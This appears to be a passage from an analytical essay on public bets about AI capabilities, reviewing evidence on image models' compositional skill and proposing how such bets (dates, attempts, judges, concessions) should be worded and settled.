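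A sceptic could win a bet on the economy even if AI models were very capable. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes an offer from the writer Freddie deBoer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029. DeBoer chose measures such as unemployment, wages and GDP because terms like AGI have no scientific definition. His measures are much clearer, but an AI could get A's on all of Caplan's exams while unemployment hardly moved. If deBoer turned out to be right, he would have shown that AI had not yet disrupted the economy.

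### Barnett's two dates

After he conceded the benchmark bet, Barnett kept 2047 as his median date for AI that transforms human life, 22 years after his date for AI that does very well on exams. One reader argued that the bet had tested the forecast that AI might be extremely dangerous by 2025 to 2029, so Barnett should accept that forecast now that he had conceded.

Barnett disagreed because he could imagine very impressive software taking a long time to change the world, for example because of government regulation or a war. He thought the transformation was most likely to come in the mid-2030s, but his median was later because many delays were possible and some could be long.

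Benchmark scores could rise quickly even if AI wasn't about to become dangerous, so the reader's inference was too strong. Suppose the chance of reaching two milestones by 2026 was 90 percent if the forecast was right and 50 percent if it was wrong. A person who had given the forecast a 10 percent chance should raise that to about 17 percent if both milestones are reached by then.

Barnett moved his date for the transformation about 23 years earlier, and his date for exams about five years earlier. But his lower estimate of how long regulation would delay AI, which he couldn't have based on a benchmark, could alone account for 10 to 17 of the 23 years.

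### Is it understanding?

Alexander used the image bet to support a claim about understanding. When he announced his win on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that a model progresses from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that we call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. He allowed that people still have much more "mental agency", but said the difference was "in degree rather than in kind". He suggested that AIs often fail where people do. For example, they can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but not three-digit ones. He used the same idea to explain why GPT-4o had failed his longer prompt.

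As his main evidence, Alexander wrote that every time critics had named something AI could never do without real understanding, AI had later done it with better pattern-matching. This record has the same bias as a list of bets that were settled early. Events can only prove "AI will never do this" wrong, so every resolved case must favour Alexander. The record would be more convincing if it included the predictions that have not been disproved.

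Marcus replied the next day that Alexander had proved a modest claim and then declared victory on the much bolder claim that models had mastered compositionality. He added that different mechanisms can produce the same picture, so a correct picture is weak evidence of how the model made it. GPT-4o had also misread its own faulty drawings when he asked it to check them.

The best test from that summer is by Marcus's collaborator Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. In July 2025 he gave GPT-4o 17 prompts that he had tried on ChatGPT in November 2024, for images such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. GPT-4o had three tries at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each failure. It failed four of the prompts, whereas ChatGPT had failed 11. In 2022 Davis had criticised Alexander for retesting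 a model only on questions that an older one got wrong. His own test included the six prompts that ChatGPT had passed, and GPT-4o passed all six.

The remaining failures fit Marcus's view better. GPT-4o could draw a bicycle with green wheels, but when Davis asked for one without wheels, it couldn't draw an unbroken chain. Davis concluded that it had no idea that a bicycle chain forms a loop. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus later found similar mistakes in a newer version, which had labelled a large gear as the rear brake. But he admitted that the average person couldn't complete his harder task of drawing and labelling a tandem with a rack and bags. If so, such mistakes distinguish AI from people with expert knowledge of bicycles, such as mechanics, but not from people in general.

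Marcus's own results count against his suspicion that companies train models on publicised failures. In *Image generation*, he reported in June 2025 that Google's newest image model, Imagen 4, failed four times out of four to draw a horse riding an astronaut. He had made that prompt famous three years earlier, so it would have been the most obvious one to fix if Google was fixing well-known failures one by one. The four prompts that GPT-4o still failed in Davis's test had also been public for some time.

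By April 2026 a user had got ChatGPT Images 2.0 to draw a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests models by asking for pelicans on bicycles, published the picture. It is only one example, and it combines two well-known prompts. But the combination was apparently new, and a model that had only memorised each scene would have had trouble putting them together.

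*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a much larger test, shows that image models are still far from mastery. It contains 801 prompts, written with AI help and chosen to be very hard for the best image models. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passes the strict test only if it meets every hard condition in the prompt. The *counterfactual* prompts, which contradict common sense, are the most similar to the fox in lipstick.

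| Image generator | All prompts | Counterfactual | Hidden calculation, such as the dice | Space and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 23.0% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompts | 33.0% | 33.0% | 55.8% | 12.5% |

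GPT-Image-1, the developers' version of the generator that won Alexander his bet, got all five of his prompts right but only about one in 20 of these. The researchers deliberately looked for prompts that models fail, so the low score doesn't measure the model's ordinary performance. But Alexander's five prompts weren't a representative sample either, and getting them all right doesn't seem enough to show "mastery" when the model gets only 5 percent of a different set right. Long prompts are also still a problem for other systems. In *Graph2Scene* (2026), a comparison of several research methods on very long prompts, every method left out objects, mixed up their properties and lost many of the relations between them.

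The row with rewritten prompts is good evidence for part of Alexander's explanation, his guess that models would do better once they could plan a picture before drawing it. When a language model first worked out what the picture should contain, the same image generator passed more than twice as many prompts. Its score on hidden calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, though its score on perspective fell. GPT-6 Astra did better still, at 40.5 percent overall, by writing a program that draws the picture. A program has to specify each object and its position, which is closer to the kind of structure Marcus thought AI needed. But Astra is itself a language model, and nobody built a separate grammar into it.

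A controlled experiment gives some support to Marcus's claim that more data alone won't solve the problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports tests that controlled which combinations of properties a vision model saw in training. For instance, a model might see red cubes and blue balls in training, then be tested on a red ball. Accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent on unseen combinations, and more examples of the same combinations didn't fix this. Training on a wider variety of combinations did help. So Marcus seems to be right about quantity, but the models could learn to combine properties without a new kind of mechanism, as Alexander would expect.

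This evidence supports Alexander's view that handling short, strange prompts didn't require a new kind of AI, and Marcus's view that models hadn't mastered compositionality in 2025. It doesn't settle whether what models do differs from human understanding only in degree. Alexander can explain any success by saying the model has learned deep enough patterns, and any failure by saying it hasn't yet, so his thesis rules out very little. The bet Marcus offered him for the end of 2027 wouldn't test it either, because the thesis allows for plenty of failures.

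A better test for a fixed limit would be a type of prompt on which models stopped improving while they improved on everything else. The closest example in Hu and colleagues' results is prompts that require knowledge of the world, such as the time difference between two countries. OpenAI's score on these rose only from 3.9 to 6.8 percent over four releases, but it reached 17.8 percent when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Even this looks more like slow progress than a fixed limit.

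## How should a bet on an AI ability be worded and settled?

All three bets had written terms, and most of the arguments that followed go back to a particular clause or to a missing one.

| Clause | Economics exams | Image prompts | AI benchmarks | Dispute it caused or prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By 30 January 2029 | On 1 June 2025 | By 1 January 2026 or 2030 | "On" should have ruled out Alexander's claim in 2022, but people argued about the pictures instead |
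| Attempts | One per exam | Ten pictures per prompt | One program per APPS problem | Marcus and Vitor thought ten tries too generous |
| Choice of model | Barnett | Alexander | Any model with a published result | Prevented quarrels over which model was the best |
| Judge | Caplan, with a limited appeal to Tabarrok | Gwern, if the bettors disagree | None | Barnett had to argue with readers himself over GPT-4's MMLU score |
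| Changes to the test | An economist can replace a flawed exam | No rule | No rule, though cheating disqualifies a result | The original terms didn't cover whether robots could replace people |
| Early settlement | No rule | No rule | Two milestones end the bet, but no procedure confirms them | Alexander announced a win that he had to withdraw |

A bet's headline should also match its criteria. Alexander's claim that AI would "master" compositionality went well beyond what his criteria tested. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has reviewers check that a headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a mismatch in a market on debt forgiveness at Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. The debt relief happened, but many traders lost money because the rules counted only forgiveness by law or executive order.

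### "On" or "by" a date

A bet that an ability will arrive "by" a certain date can end as soon as it does, so the result shows roughly when the ability arrived. But the yes side gets more chances to win by luck. Suppose a model that isn't good enough has a 5 percent chance of passing the test anyway. If the yes side tries such a model every three months for three years, the chance of at least one pass is 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²).

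If a bet is about what AI can do "on" a certain date, there is one test, on that date, and any earlier claim of victory is premature. This wording suits a question about what AI can do at a given time. The yes side has to wait but gives up little else, because AI rarely loses an ability. The main risk is that the best model is unavailable that day.

The exam bet uses the word "by" and takes whichever midterms are most recent at the time. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that professors may have rewritten their exams by 2028 if AI has become good at them, and suggested using the six latest midterms from 2023 instead. But those exams would have had more time to leak into training data. Caplan could have avoided both problems by writing six exams in 2023 and keeping them secret, but that would have been a lot of work for a $500 bet.

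*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms agreed by Moll's and MacAskill's groups, has the best "by" clause. MacAskill's side wins as soon as an official release shows growth of at least 15 percent. The government publishes the figures every quarter, so neither side chooses when to test. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, though, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Revisions don't reopen a settled bet.

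### Attempts and prompts

The best of ten pictures shows how useful a model is to a patient user. The success rate on first attempts is a better measure of whether the model understands prompts, and Barnett and Besiroglu chose first attempts for their programming milestone.

Testing many different prompts measures a success rate better than generating many pictures from a few prompts. If a model can always draw half of all possible prompts and can never draw the rest, a hundred pictures from ten prompts are no more informative than one picture from each. The measured rate will typically miss the true 50 percent by about 16 points (√(0.25/10) ≈ 0.16). With a hundred different prompts, the typical error is 5 points.

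Fixed public prompts let both sides see exactly what they are betting on, and anyone with access to the model can check the result. But a company can train its model on those prompts. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when he retested Marcus's old questions on GPT-3, he also tried a similar new question each time, in case OpenAI had added the published ones by hand. He concluded that it hadn't.

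Unseen prompts avoid the problem, but neither side will want the other to write them. The bettors could agree on lists and let a computer draw from them at random on the day. Ten styles, 20 characters, 20 places, 20 animals, 20 objects and ten positions for the object give 16 million prompts, far too many for a company to practise one by one. The lists would need to be chosen with care, because some combinations, such as a dog with a collar around its neck, are too easy.

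### Judges

Naming a judge takes little effort, and the judge can deal with problems that nobody foresaw, such as the yellow tint in GPT-4o's picture of the basketball. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes the underlying choice between writing detailed rules in advance and stating general principles with an agreed procedure for deciding the details later.

Bettors who want to leave details for later should still choose the arbiter at the start. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* discusses a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and the dispute had to go to an arbiter. The growth bet has the same weakness, because its terms leave the choice of arbiter until there is a dispute, when each side may know which candidates would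 favor it.

One judge's taste can decide a close case, especially if the judge knows which model is being tested. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* allow only the site's staff, not a question's author, to make rulings. By that standard, Caplan shouldn't mark the exams in his own bet. Several of his readers suggested mixing the AI's answers with his students' papers so that he wouldn't know which were which. This would work only with an exam he was about to mark anyway, and GPT-4's long answers might have given it away.

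Pictures are easier to judge blind, as Surge AI's raters did when they compared Imagen with DALL-E 2. A panel needs a rule for how many raters must agree, because Imagen's score in 2022 could be zero, one or two depending on the rule. It also needs a check on its strictness. Surge AI asked some of its raters to draw a robot farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral, and mixing drawings like these with the model's pictures would show whether the panel ever accepts a correct one.

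### One test or several milestones

Metaculus recommends asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met, a test associated with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Is AGI only a few years off?" would fail this test. In such cases Metaculus suggests asking several specific questions instead, roughly as Barnett and Besiroglu did with their seven milestones.

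But they agreed to lose if any two occurred, so the two easiest could decide the bet. Writing seven sets of criteria also gave them more chances to make mistakes. Barnett later regretted using 2022 dollars in the inflation adjustment for the training run. A reader suggested that he raise the threshold to three or four milestones if he bet again. In the 2026 bet, a higher threshold would have made the result depend on MMLU, APPS and the training run, the three unclear milestones.

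Seven small bets, each with its own odds, would have been more informative. The yes side would have won the Olympiad bet and apparently lost the dishwasher and Tesla bets. A dispute over APPS would have affected only a seventh of the money.

### Conceding early

A concession makes it clear to everyone that a bettor has changed his mind, and it can save years of argument over a small sum. But it also means that nobody tests the criteria. After Barnett and Besiroglu conceded, for example, the bettors had no reason to find out whether any model had met the MMLU condition.

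A bettor can also change his mind in public without conceding. Caplan subtitled his post on GPT-4's first A "When the answers change, I change my mind", but in the same post he declined to concede, and the bet continued.

Waiting can look like bad faith, though. In 2016 a reader accused Caplan of trying to "chisel" his way out of the Brexit bet. David Henderson, who had $100 at stake against him, replied under Caplan's post that Caplan had not lost yet. Two other readers thought he would lose when the government invoked Article 50, the treaty clause for leaving the European Union. By their reading, Caplan would have lost in March 2017, when Britain invoked it, but he went on to win the bet.

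A reversible concession is a compromise, but the one in the benchmark bet had no date or test. A better version would name both and require the winner to return the money if the judge found at the deadline that the criteria had not been met. On an even bet of $500, a bettor with a 10 percent chance of winning gives up $100 on average by conceding for good. If he can get the money back, he gives up only the use of it until the deadline. Someone still has to check the criteria then, so a reversible concession saves less time than a final one.

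Barnett and Besiroglu had also offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, because they thought a distant payoff was a weak incentive. Shorter contracts might also have let a bettor who had changed his mind settle at the end of one and not enter the next.

For a small bet between friends, it is sensible to let a concession settle the bet. If the bettors want to produce public evidence about AI, a bettor who expects to lose should say so at once but still let the test go ahead.

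### The image bet, rewritten

Alexander and Vitor could have combined these choices as follows.

1. Alexander wins if, on 1 June 2025, the image model he chooses gets at least 20 of 40 prompts right, with one picture for each prompt.
2. A computer draws the prompts that day from lists that both bettors approved in 2022. The five original prompts are only examples.
3. If the model refuses to draw people, a robot dressed for the part replaces each person, for example "a robot dressed as a farmer". Any other change needs the consent of both bettors.
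4. Ten raters who know nothing about the model or the bet see each picture with its prompt. A picture passes if at least seven of them accept every detail. Ten drawings by people, some with deliberate mistakes, are mixed in as a check.
5. Alexander may demand two early tests, with new prompts and at his own expense. To win early he needs 24 pictures out of 40, and neither bettor announces a result before the raters have finished.
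6. If a score is within one picture of the bar, a second panel judges the same pictures and its count is final. Gwern decides anything the terms don't cover, with Cassander as his backup.
7. Either bettor may concede and pay early, but the test on 1 June 2025 still takes place, and the money goes back if the result contradicts the concession.

The 50 percent bar is arbitrary, and Vitor might have asked for a higher one, but it is much stricter than the original rule. A model that gets 30 percent of its pictures right would almost certainly have won the original bet, but it has less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 20 out of 40 right. That chance rises to over 99 percent for a model that gets 70 percent of its pictures right.

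The higher bar for early tests makes a lucky win less likely. A model that gets 40 percent of its pictures right has a 13 percent chance of getting 20 right in a single test. If Alexander could test it three times at that bar, his chance would rise to 34 percent. Requiring 24 in the two early tests keeps his chance at about 14 percent.

If ten raters each judge fifty pictures, they make 500 judgments, which takes a little over four hours in total at half a minute each. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. Paying the raters could also use up much of the $100 at stake, so the bettors might prefer a smaller panel.

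### Imagen and GPT-4o under the new terms

Imagen would have failed an early test in September 2022. Surge AI's ratings apparently cover the four pictures per prompt that Alexander had published, which he had chosen to include the best of each ten. Only three pictures, all of the cat, had the support of at least seven raters. Since the best pictures for the other prompts failed, the unpublished ones for those prompts presumably would have failed too, and only the six unpublished cat pictures are in doubt. Imagen therefore got between 3 and 9 of its 50 pictures right, or 6 to 18 percent, when it needed 60 percent.

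These ratings can't show how Imagen would have done on other prompts, or with robots dressed as farmers. Surge AI doesn't say whether the raters in this test knew about the bet. But Imagen was so far below the threshold that none of this is likely to matter.

DALL-E 3 missed the original target by a single prompt, but would have failed clearly with 22 percent of its pictures right. Imagen 3 is the hardest case. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the forum user posted up to four pictures per prompt and accepted three of the four llamas and none of the ravens. He seemed happy with the cats, foxes and farmers that Google's filter had let through, which suggests a success rate of roughly 70 percent. Without the foxes, which Alexander rejected, the rate would be about 50 percent. An early claim in December 2024 could therefore have depended on whether the raters thought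 the foxes were wearing lipstick.

GPT-4o would probably have won the bet in June 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, all five published GPT-4o pictures were correct on the first attempt. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand, five successes in a row leave less than a 2 percent chance that the true rate is below 50 percent (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

That calculation relies on Alexander's marking, and he knew which model he was judging and had money at stake. If a panel had agreed with readers about the orange ball, the broken lines in the stained glass and the doubtful factory, only two of the five pictures would have passed. The prompts were also public. Some people tried new prompts on GPT-4o, but they chose the prompts and judged the pictures themselves, knowing which model had made them.
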